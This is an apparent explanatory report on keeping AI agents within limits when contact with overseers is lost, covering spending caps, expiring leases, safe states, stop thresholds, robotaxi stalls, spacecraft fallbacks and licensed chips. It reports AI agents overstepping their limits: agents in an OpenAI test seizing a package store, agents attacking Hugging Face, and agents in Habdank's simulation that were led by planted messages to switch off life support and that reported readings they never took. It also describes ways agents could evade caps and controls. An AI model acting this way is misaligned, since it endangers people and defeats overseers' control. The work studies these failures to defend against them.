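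Now suppose 20 sub-agents do this work, each at the single agent's speed. If each has its own $5,000 cap, together they can spend $100,000, over four times what the single agent could have spent without any cap. If they share one $5,000 cap instead, they would reach it in two and a half minutes.

A shared cap is harder to enforce. If the 20 sub-agents have spent $4,800 of a $5,000 cap and all check the balance at the same moment, each sees $200 left, and together they could bring the total to $8,800. The payment system can prevent this by reserving the money before it approves each payment, but a sub-agent that cannot reach the shared account cannot reserve money. The overseer could instead give each sub-agent $250 at the start. That would keep spending within the cap, but if each payment were $200, every sub-agent could make only one, and the remaining $1,000 would go unused.

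The cap must also cover the whole task. If it resets whenever a program renews the four-hour lease, the agent can spend $30,000 a day. The estimate of harm per action should assume the worst plausible result, which may be far more than the action's price. For example, an agent could spend $200 on a server and use it to attack somebody else.

### Seven kinds of limit

A limit on place confines an agent to certain machines or networks. A firewall can enforce this limit by blocking connections to any other address, but the agent may get out through a permitted machine that has wider access. Agents in OpenAI's test, for example, took control of the package store they were allowed to use. A drone usually has to check its own position, so an enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals could lead it out of its permitted area.

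A limit on targets lists the accounts, files or people that an agent may affect. The service that receives the agent's requests can check each one against this list. The limit fails if an entry covers more than the overseer realised, such as an approved email address that forwards to thousands of people.

Limits on tools are easy to enforce, because the program that connects the agent to its tools can refuse any that the overseer has not approved. But a tool that runs arbitrary code can do most of what other tools do. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes an action's requested effects from its actual effects, since an updated tool may do more than its description suggests.

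A bank or payment provider can check an agent's spending against a limit by keeping a running total. The total doesn't include later charges, such as those from a subscription that renews for years, or harm that involves no spending, such as deleting a customer's database.

It is better to count an agent's effects where they occur than to count its actions at a gateway between the agent and its tools. One command can delete a thousand files, and a script may count as one action however long it runs. The storage service, for example, can count deleted files.

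The platform that launches agents can limit the number of copies, but it cannot detect copies that an agent starts on a server rented elsewhere. A limit on how many run at once also does not restrict successors, such as the agent in OpenAI's test that inherited another agent's notes.

The last kind of limit bars irreversible acts. A service can often enforce it with a delay, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding payments for a day, but it cannot take back a secret once the agent has disclosed it. Whether an act is reversible also depends on what else has happened. An agent could delete a backup while the original still exists, and then delete the original. A checker might allow both deletions if its records still listed the backup.

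### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Limits of this kind already apply to American weapons that select their own targets. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires these weapons to complete an attack within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If a weapon cannot do so, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. A weapon that has lost contact cannot get that input, so it must break off the attack.

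Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the directive, explains that the 2012 original limited only time and that the 2023 version added a geographic limit. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, so an inspector can check one of these weapons only against what its commander intended, whereas a mine can be checked against the 30-day limit in Amended Protocol II.

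The directive has become less explicit about lost communications. The Department of Defense's 2012 version covered semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was mounted on an unmanned vehicle and communications failed or degraded, it was not to select and attack new targets by itself. It could presumably still finish an attack on a target the operator had already chosen.

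The 2023 version has no such clause. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The approval process keeps some of the old protection. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails would have an autonomous mode, and senior officials must normally approve weapons with such a mode before formal development and again before fielding.

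Another change in 2023 made the communication link more important. Under the old version, certain defensive weapons could skip this senior review only if people were stationed with them. Scharre notes that those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new version lets a network of such weapons defend a base from elsewhere, where there may be nobody near enough to do that.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It is a useful template because it combines time and geographic limits and states what happens when the weapon cannot stay within them.

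The 2023 text still appears to be in force. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, had written to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid revision. His letter listed geographic limits and the ability to terminate an attack among the directive's existing safeguards.

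Congress may put some of these safeguards into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that would require ways to stop autonomous weapons and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. In the summer, it was uncertain whether the bill would pass. Manual control would be little help if nobody could contact the weapon, so there would still need to be limits on how long and where it could operate.

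### Permission that shrinks as contact ages

An overseer does not have to choose between full permission and none. The agent's permissions can shrink in steps as the time since its last contact grows. The agent with $200 payments and a four-hour lease might have this schedule:

| Time since last contact | What the agent may do | Most it can spend in this period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | Make payments of up to $200 | $1,000 |
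| 10 minutes to 1 hour | Make payments of up to $20 | $500 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Read files and draft documents | $0 |
| Over 4 hours | Nothing | $0 |

At 30 actions an hour, the agent can spend at most $1,500 after losing contact, compared with $24,000 under the plain lease. An outage of less than ten minutes does not interrupt its work. The overseer can build the schedule from three leases of different lengths, all renewed together, so each service needs only a clock and does not have to detect the loss of contact. The main weakness is that a misbehaving agent could rush its most harmful actions into the first ten minutes. The payment service should enforce the rate of 30 actions an hour, because an agent that can exceed it could spend more than $1,500.

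### Permission that depends on evidence

Loss of contact is only one reason to trust an agent less. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes ACCA, a system that ties an agent's permissions to current evidence that it can use them safely. The person or organisation responsible sets the maximum permissions, and within that limit they expand or shrink with the evidence, which must be valid and applicable to present conditions.

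Shajari's main example is a trading agent that passed its evaluation in calm markets. If the market becomes very volatile, the evaluation no longer applies, even though the agent has not changed. ACCA could then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval for each trade, or restrict it to recommending trades. When the agent is out of contact, nobody can approve its trades, so requiring approval prevents it from trading.

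ACCA also handles orders already in a queue. Each change in the agent's permissions raises a version number, and each approved order carries the version number that was in force when the system approved it. If an order approved under version 41 reaches the checkpoint when version 42 is in force, the checkpoint rejects it. This shortens the time in which an order approved under old permissions can still be carried out, but it works only if the checkpoint sits directly in front of the action and has the latest version number.

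Shajari tested ACCA with automated scenarios in which a trading agent sent orders through a local gateway to a simulated broker. The scenarios covered reducing and restoring permissions and rejecting outdated orders. They are evidence that the software can follow its rules in one setting. They do not show, and Shajari does not claim, that the rules rely on the right evidence or that ACCA would prevent harm in other fields.

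Zhang and Zhang are more concerned with agents that change themselves by storing memories, adding tools or starting sub-agents. A user might authorise a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The agent might then replace a local test with one that uses the network and give a sub-agent the job of releasing the software. If the original permission carries over, the sub-agent may be able to publish software even though the user had only considered a diagnosis.

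Their solution has two parts. The user lists the kinds of change that the permission can survive, and any other change suspends it. The Pentagon's directive similarly requires a new review for a substantially modified weapon. The user also sets a ceiling on the effects the agent may have. Below the ceiling, permissions can shrink freely but can grow only if the agent meets set conditions, such as passing tests. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

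Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent stays under the ceiling, using a chain in which ⊆ means "is contained in":

Actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ current permissions ⊆ ceiling

The proof holds only if a monitor checks every protected effect, an action never does more than it requests, sub-agents' permissions also stay within a ceiling set by the user, and the agent cannot tamper with the monitor. The second condition is probably the hardest to meet, because it is difficult to know everything a command will do before it runs. The proof is about a formal model, so it does not measure how often real systems would meet these conditions.

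The ceiling is also a set of permitted effects, and the proof checks each effect separately without adding them up. Twenty sub-agents could each make permitted payments and together spend far too much. Zhang and Zhang's model allows for budgets alongside the ceiling, and an overseer would need a single budget that all the sub-agents share.

Evidence is less useful for expanding an agent's permissions when the agent produces it. An agent that can pass its own tests may gain every permission up to the ceiling, so Zhang and Zhang treat the ceiling on permissions as the only guarantee against a hostile agent. A tighter guarantee needs something outside the agent's control, such as an independent evaluator or a new human signature. An agent that has lost contact with both the evaluator and the human who signs should never gain permissions, however well it appears to be doing.

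### Tasks that nobody can scope in advance

The usual objection to scope limits is that overseers give agents open-ended tasks because they do not know what the work will involve. An agent investigating a slow website might need to examine the database, the network or a supplier's software. Zhang and Zhang accept that nobody can configure such an agent in advance for every task and tool. Broad permissions would give it more power than it needs, while narrow ones would block useful work or produce so many approval requests that people stop reading them.

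An overseer can limit the consequences of an agent's actions without listing the acts it permits. For example, an agent could investigate a problem with a company's website by any method, provided that it spent no more than $5,000, changed only a test copy of the site and sent no customer data outside the company. The overseer would not need to guess the cause of the problem in advance.

This works well where someone can count or undo the consequences, but less well for information. The agent may have good reasons both to read customer records and to write to a supplier, and it could leak the records by including them in a message to the supplier. Zhang and Zhang's proof does not rule this out, and a cap on the number of messages would not help if one message contained the whole database.

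Some tasks also end with a step that the ceiling should exclude. Repairing the website, for example, requires changing the live site, which could take it offline. If the overseer requires a new grant for that step, an agent that has lost contact can prepare and test the repair but cannot install it, so the site stays slow until the agent can reach somebody.

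## What an agent should do when contact is lost

An agent that loses contact while it repairs a live website may do more harm by stopping halfway than by finishing, because it could leave the site offline. Switching off is only one possible safe state, the condition that designers want a system to enter when something goes wrong. There are at least six:

| Safe state | Where it suits | Main risk |
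|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Collecting information for a report | The agent leaves something half done |
| Finish the current step, then stop | Moving money between accounts | The step takes too long or is itself the problem |
| Hold position | A drone that can hover, or a trading agent that keeps its investments but makes no new trades | The fuel runs out or the market moves |
| Return to a known point | A drone that flies home, or a program that restores the last working version of a website | The agent cannot find the point, or the point is out of date |
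| Hand over to a simpler system | Heating that a thermostat can control | The simpler system has broken without anyone noticing |
| Continue with fewer powers | Watching a website for faults without changing it | The agent still acts without supervision |

Whether an agent should stop immediately or finish its current step depends mostly on how an unfinished task would affect other people. If it stops after taking $5,000 from one account but before paying it into another, someone is left $5,000 short. Finishing the step is safer, as long as each step is short and leaves the accounts balanced. The agent should also have a time limit for finishing, in case the step never ends.

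A system can also move through several of these states in turn, as an agent does when its permissions shrink in steps.

The space probe Voyager 2 kept running with fewer functions after a fault on 25 January 2020. Its protective software switched off all five working science instruments, according to NASA JPL's *Voyager 2 Returns to Normal Operations* (2020). The instruments were back on and returning normal data by early March.

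### Systems that have to keep working

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air the way a train can stop on the track, so engineers make its vital systems fail-operational, meaning that the systems keep working after a failure, usually because a backup takes over. Airliners with electronic controls carry several flight computers. On an Airbus, if the computers lose reliable data from their sensors, they drop some automatic protections and give the pilots more direct control. Hospital ventilators have batteries for similar reasons, and staff keep a hand-operated pump nearby.

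Under American rules, an airline pilot who loses radio contact in clear weather stays in clear weather and lands as soon as practicable, while one in cloud follows the route that controllers last assigned. Controllers know these rules, so they can keep other aircraft out of the way. An AI agent's fallback should be just as predictable to the people and systems around it.

A few nuclear systems are the opposite of fail-safe, because lost contact can lead to an attack. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government and nobody can be reached. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s. By most accounts, it allowed a small crew in a bunker to launch missiles if leaders had activated the system in a crisis, sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and the links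 to the high command had failed.

Such a system is meant to convince an enemy that killing the country's leaders would not prevent retaliation. This reasoning does not apply to AI agents. If an agent gained powers whenever it lost contact with its overseers, anyone who wanted it to use those powers would have a reason to cut the link, and the agent itself might too.

### When silence justifies stopping

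Most silences are harmless, so an overseer has to weigh the risk of letting a dangerous agent continue against the cost of stopping a healthy one. Let *q* be the chance that a silence means real trouble, *H* the harm of continuing if it does, and *S* the harm of stopping if it does not:

Expected harm of continuing = *q* × *H*

Expected harm of stopping = (1 − *q*) × *S*

Stopping is better when *q* × *H* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *S*, which is the same as

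*q* > *S* / (*S* + *H*)

*H* should include only harm that stopping would prevent. Suppose a research agent loses $50 of work whenever it stops, and would do $10,000 of damage if it continued while something was wrong. Then *S* is $50, and *H* is $9,950 because stopping would still lose the $50. The agent should stop if the chance that something is wrong is above 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%.

Stopping is much more expensive for an agent that controls the cooling in a vaccine store and buys the electricity. If it stops, $900,000 of vaccine spoils. If it continues while something is wrong, it ruins the vaccine and wastes $100,000 on electricity. Stopping in that case would save only the $100,000, so *H* is $100,000, *S* is $900,000 and the threshold is 90%.

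A thermostat that takes over when the agent stops would lower the threshold considerably. If the thermostat is less efficient and uses an extra $5,000 of electricity, *S* falls to $5,000 and *H* rises to $995,000, which gives a threshold of 0.5%, the same as for the research agent. Making stopping cheaper in this way is often easier than getting a better estimate of *q*.

An overseer can estimate *q* from past silences, and *q* normally rises the longer a silence lasts. Suppose that 10 of the last 1,000 silences involved real trouble and did not end by themselves. Of the 990 harmless ones, 10 lasted more than an hour and 1 lasted more than six hours. The chance of trouble is then 1% when a silence begins, 50% after an hour (10 out of 20) and 91% after six hours (10 out of 11).

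The research agent should therefore stop as soon as a silence begins. Over 1,000 silences, this would waste $50,000 of work but prevent $100,000 of damage. The vaccine agent should also stop immediately if it has a thermostat, and otherwise only after six hours. By then, a faulty agent may already have ruined the vaccine and wasted most of the money, in which case stopping achieves little.

The rule is only as good as these estimates. A new kind of agent has no record of past silences, and the worst harm it could do may be hard to estimate. If *H* is enormous, the threshold is close to zero and the agent should stop whenever it misses a signal, which is practical only if stopping does little harm.

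### A helicopter that did not return

An agent's fallback for lost contact can itself fail. On 2 August 2010, the U.S. Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing over 3,000 pounds, at Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal reported that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter's software should have brought it back to base. Instead, it flew 23 miles north and northwest into restricted airspace near Washington, a Navy captain confirmed in a statement quoted in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010).

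According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, the Navy's unmanned Fire Scout helicopter was about 40 miles from the capital. Its operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy blamed a software anomaly and restricted Fire Scout flights, while The Register also mentions user error.

Returning to base requires working navigation, the right destination and software that starts the manoeuvre. Developers should test this fallback by actually cutting the link, and have a simpler one ready in case it fails. The second ground station was at least as important as the fallback, because it gave the operators another way to contact the helicopter.

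### Spacecraft that try to restore contact

Deep-space probes are programmed to treat silence as a fault to repair. They carry a command-loss timer, a countdown that restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the timer on Cassini, NASA's Saturn probe. If several days passed without a command, Cassini's software responded as if the probe could no longer receive them. It switched off non-essential equipment, put the probe in a predictable state and waited 15 hours for engineers to get through. If they failed, it began swapping radio parts and antennas, pausing five to seven hours between groups of changes. Finally, it switched to the backup computer and started again.

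Cassini's automatic search for contact continued until a command arrived. Its other automatic responses eventually disabled themselves, so that a false alarm could not keep them running forever. An endless search makes sense for a probe because a probe that nobody can command is useless.

CAPSTONE, a small NASA spacecraft orbiting the Moon, stopped receiving commands on 26 January 2023 but stayed healthy and kept sending data to Earth. On 6 February an onboard timer restarted the spacecraft, which cleared the fault and restored contact, according to NASA's *CAPSTONE to Test Technologies After Recovery from Communications Issue* (2023). CAPSTONE had lost contact once before, when a badly formatted command disabled its radio. A software fault prevented the automatic restart that should have followed immediately, but NASA reports that other onboard software eventually cleared the problem.

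The timer on STEREO-B, a probe that studied the Sun, had a much worse outcome. It restarted the probe after 72 hours without contact, and engineers could not change that limit. The Sun was going to block communications for more than three months, so STEREO-B would have to restart every three days. To prepare, engineers deliberately stayed silent for 72 hours. The probe restarted as planned on 1 October 2014, but engineers lost contact immediately afterwards. NASA Watch's *Loss of Contact with STEREO Behind* (2014) quotes a statement in which NASA said it suspected a series of problems in the guidance and control system. Fox, in *NASA Establishes Contact With STEREO Mission*, reports that engineers picked up a signal again on 21 August 2016, after 22 months. They never fully recovered the probe, and NASA stopped trying in 2018.

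The test was sensible, since the same restart would have happened a few months later anyway. But restarting is a risky response to lost contact if the system might not come back in a working state. A timer with a fixed period also cannot allow for an expected outage. An overseer who plans to disconnect an agent for a weekend should be able to set a longer period in advance, up to a maximum that the agent cannot change.

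An AI agent should copy Cassini's persistence only within strict limits. Cassini could only rearrange its own equipment, but an AI agent that tried as hard to restore contact might break into another network, use someone else's credentials or start a copy of itself on a computer with a better connection. The overseer should decide in advance which channels the agent may try, and set its other permissions to switch off while it tries them.

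### Many agents stopping at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put its traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge in requests left the remote workers with a backlog, so cars had to wait longer for answers. Waymo did not report a broken communication link.

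According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fleet at only 800 to 1,000, so the authority may have counted some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

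At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, so this example uses invented numbers to show how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose 10 workers support 1,000 cars and take a minute to answer each request. If each car normally asks for help once every five hours of driving, the workers receive about three requests a minute and can easily keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask after every 15 minutes of driving, the workers would need to answer about 67 requests a minute to keep all the cars moving. They can answer only 10, so each car gets an answer once every 100 minutes on average, driving for 15 of those minutes and sitting stuck for the other 85.

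Stopping in traffic may not count as a safe state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith repeats a long-held argument that the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition", its term for a safe state, needs a minimum standard. A car that stops in a busy lane where a human driver would not should arguably fall into a lower category of automation. Smith also noticed that some of the cars were blocking others, so workers who dealt with each car separately might not be able to clear the jam. This criticism is convincing because a car that stops may protect its own passengers while making everyone else less safe.

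More than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu also stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Some passengers were stuck on elevated roads for up to two hours. Police said that nobody was hurt and that they suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, says that Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan lost their connection to the company's cloud computers and stopped where they were as a precaution. It also reports several rear-end collisions. Its explanation for the stoppage is not an official finding, but if it is right, a fallback that made sense for one car caused a traffic jam when a shared connection failed. The article adds that a draft national standard would require self-driving systems to handle lost communications without depending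 on remote help.

An overseer should therefore estimate *S* for all the agents that would stop together. One stalled taxi delays a few drivers, but a thousand can block ambulances across a city, which can be far more than a thousand times as harmful. The same problem affects office software. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that shutting down a widely used AI model could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it.

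Staggering the shutdowns keeps most agents running through a short outage. If 1,000 agents each stop at a random moment in the hour after they lose contact, only about 167 will have stopped when a ten-minute outage ends. But about 500 will still be running after half an hour. That could be dangerous if contact was lost because something is seriously wrong, since copies of one AI model may all have the same fault. A better compromise is to remove every agent's most dangerous powers immediately and stagger only the loss of useful services. Each vehicle also needs somewhere to stop without blocking the others.

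Operators can sometimes act before they lose contact with an agent. Waymo said it had reduced its San Francisco area fleet before pausing the service at around 11:00 on 18 November 2026, when a storm flooded streets there (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Some cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*), but a smaller fleet leaves fewer cars to rescue.

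### Stops that an opponent causes

If an agent stops when it loses contact, anyone who can cut its link can stop it. A thief could jam the connection of a robot that guards a warehouse, and a company could do the same to a competitor's delivery drones. This also makes estimates of *q* based on past outages less reliable, because an opponent can cause as many outages as it likes.

Electronic door locks raise the same problem. A lock that opens when the power fails lets people escape from a fire but also lets in a burglar who cuts the power, while one that stays shut could trap people inside. Many buildings therefore use doors that stay locked from the outside but always open from the inside. The warehouse robot's fallback could likewise leave the alarm on and the outer doors locked, and remove the robot's power to unlock them, so that the thief would gain very little by jamming the link.

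If an agent has a second link over a different network, an opponent must cut both links to isolate it. Digital signatures on the overseer's messages prevent an opponent from forging a renewal, but they do not stop jamming. An agent that kept running whenever it suspected jamming would also be dangerous, because it could treat any loss of oversight as an attack.

An opponent can also leave the link alone and give the agent a false reason to stop something. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents ran the life-support equipment of a simulated lunar base, with instructions to keep its four crew members alive. In some runs, Habdank planted messages in the data that the agents had to read, to see whether the agents would switch the equipment off. The messages could not alter the equipment or its sensors, so any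 shutdown was the agent's own action.

Agents shut down life support in 90 runs of the main experiment, and the whole crew died in 30 of those runs. Agents restored the equipment at least once in 45 runs, but switched it off again in 26 of those. No agent shut down life support in 38 full-length runs without planted messages.

The results varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 5 never shut the equipment down. Under the conditions most favourable to the attacker, GPT-5.6 shut it down in 16 of 17 runs, Grok 4.7 in all six, and GPT-6 in only 1 of 33. The samples are small, and Habdank had chosen the messages because they worked on earlier models, so GPT-6 might do worse against messages written for it. The simulation is also too simple to predict what would happen on a real base.

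Even so, the experiment is good evidence that an agent should not be able to switch off equipment that people's lives depend on just because it has read a convincing argument. Habdank concludes that designers should set rules outside the model for which sources may change a life-critical duty. For example, a separate controller could keep the oxygen supply on while people are inside, whatever the agent requests. The agent could still lose its powers at any time, as long as the controller kept the air breathable. Some agents also stop their own work in response to planted requests, which is less dangerous but can still be harmful.

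### Winding down and restarting

An agent that loses contact should leave its work in a state that somebody can reverse or continue. It should save its progress, cancel orders that have not yet gone out, and release any files or equipment it has reserved. This takes time, so its permission to do new work should end a little before its permission to tidy up. The tidying also needs a hard time limit, because an agent could otherwise keep running by never finishing it. If the agent crashes, a separate program should be able to clean up.

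The agent should also record what it finished, what it left undone and why it stopped, and store that record somewhere it doesn't control. Morgan describes a similar requirement for spacecraft, which have to keep enough information for engineers to reconstruct faults and the automatic responses to them. An independent log of the agent's actions is more trustworthy than the agent's own account, particularly if the loss of contact signalled real trouble. Habdank found that some agents reported readings they had never taken.

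People who depend on the agent need to know that it has stopped and what they should do. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the account of a robotaxi passenger in Wuhan who saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, so the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached customer service, who blamed a network fault and said it was all right to get out. The door opened normally. A message on the screen could have explained this from the start, although getting out would have been bad advice for someone on an elevated road. An agent that has lost its connection cannot send notices over that link, so the service that detects the silence has to send some of them.

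Finally, the overseer should decide in advance who may restart the agent and what they must check first. On the spacecraft that Morgan describes, a routine sequence of commands does not restart by itself after a fault cancels it, but a critical one resumes once the automatic response has finished. Engineers on the ground then diagnose the fault and restore normal operations. Similarly, an AI agent could resume harmless work automatically after a brief outage with a known cause. After a long or unexplained outage, it should wait for a person to read the record and approve the restart.

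Restarting in stages limits the damage if the fault is still there. Baidu's taxis returned to Wuhan in August 2026, about four months after the failure, starting with outlying districts. By early September, however, Baidu had not published the cause or explained what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily. Passengers therefore could not tell whether another lost connection would leave them stranded.

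## Where the limits are enforced and how backups fail together

A rule about when an agent must stop has no effect unless some part of the system enforces it. There are five main places to do this, listed here from the closest to the agent to the furthest away:

| Layer | What makes the agent stop | Who controls it | Which agents escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The agent recognises that its time is up | The company that trained the model | Agents that misjudge the time, ignore the limit or run on a retrained model |
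| Software that runs the agent | The program stops calling the model | Whoever operates the agent | Agents that gain administrator rights or move to another machine |
| Online services | They refuse expired credentials | Each service | Agents that steal other credentials or don't need the service |
| Machine or chip | The rental ends or the chip's licence runs out | The cloud provider or whoever signs the licences | Agents on private machines with ordinary chips |
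| Money | Nobody pays for more computing | The owner, bank or payment provider | Agents that earn money, steal computing or use a machine that somebody already owns |

Trained shutdown behaviour stays with the model wherever it runs, but it works only if the agent cooperates. A timer is most precise in the software that runs the agent, where it can stop one agent without stopping others. However, an agent that breaks out of its sandbox could tamper with that software.

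OpenAI has changed how its staff use this software layer since the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, staff who receive an alert must now pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is an improvement on the decision in June to let the run continue, but for now the pause still depends on a person.

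MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a kill switch that works on credentials instead. An operator can use it to block a single request, one agent or a whole company account. The agent's program may keep running, but the services it needs reject its requests. Someone has to trigger the switch, so it won't help with an agent that everyone has forgotten.

Cloud providers can already suspend a customer's account. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this as ready to use, but notes that customers can move to a provider in a less regulated country and that suspension doesn't affect machines on a customer's own premises. A one-month server rental also expires on its own, unless the contract renews automatically.

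### How a chip licence would work

Cloud providers cannot switch off smuggled chips in private buildings. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed a way to disable such chips. A security module on each AI chip would check for an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and block the chip from working if the licence was not current.

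The reason for using an expiry here is the same as for a mine. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

The chip needs some way to tell when its licence has run out. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, uses a counter:

1. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
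2. The chip checks the signature, its own name and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. The chip records the number in memory that its owner cannot easily alter, so the owner cannot use the licence twice.
4. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until it finds another valid licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under a week.

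A counter works even if the chip has the wrong date, which was the problem that kept the Code Red worm alive. But it measures work instead of time, so an unused licence never expires. An owner could save up licences and keep the chip running for months after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they grant new ones. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a proposal for building compliance checks into AI hardware, calls for a real-time clock protected by tamper detection, which could make a licence expire on a fixed date. A chip with both a counter and a clock would be harder to abuse.

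Memory also limits how short each licence can be. A chip may have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences, because the most secure kind of memory cannot be erased. If a chip can record 100 licences and lasts five years, each licence has to cover about 18 days of use, and an unwanted agent could keep running for most of that time.

Petrie's 2025 design avoids this limit and is much harder to break. It scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential operation. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence issued in reply to that number, so old licences can't be reused. Each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the widely used NVIDIA H100 AI chip.

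Designers also have to decide what happens at expiry. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for a chip that either shuts down or continues at reduced capacity. Ansari describes one scheme that cuts performance to 1%. An hour's work would then take more than four days, which would cripple most agents but not stop them.

### What exists now

Some of the parts already exist. The H100 chip checks that its firmware is genuine and refuses older versions, and Petrie thought in 2024 that a software update could bring an early form of licensing to such chips within a year. Fist (2024) reports that in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security demonstrated how an Intel processor's security module can restrict unauthorised use of an AI model.

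No AI chip on sale needs a regulator's licence to run. In April 2026, Ansari still listed chip off-switches among the ideas that need research and lack working prototypes. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari cites another four years for such chips to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ordinary chips would keep working during that time, and afterwards for as long as their owners could maintain them.

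Location checks are much closer to general use. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require cloud providers outside the United States to verify where their chips are (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). The Chip Security Act, a U.S. bill against chip smuggling, would also require some way to verify location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that would accept periodic inspections. These measures may reveal that a chip is missing, but they don't stop an agent from using it. One draft of the bill prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

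The industry's public statements about feasibility deserve some caution. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account.

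### The dispute over off-switches in chips

NVIDIA's 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* firmly opposes built-in kill switches, arguing that they would help hackers and create a single point of failure. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers soon found flaws in the chip that outsiders could exploit.

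This argument works better against a secret remote command than against a public licence. A thief who stole the key for signing licences could keep smuggled chips running, but could not use it to switch off other people's chips. The single point of failure is a more serious problem. If an attacker destroyed the signing key, or kept the licensing office offline for longer than the licences last, every chip that needed those licences would stop. NVIDIA points out that its chips are used in medical scanners and air traffic systems, although CNAS would apply licences mainly to chips in data centres.

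Petrie proposes backup copies of the key, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days to give operators time to restore a broken link. Several organisations could also share the power to sign. If each licence needed signatures from any two of three organisations, a thief with one key could not forge a licence, and the loss of one key would not stop the chips.

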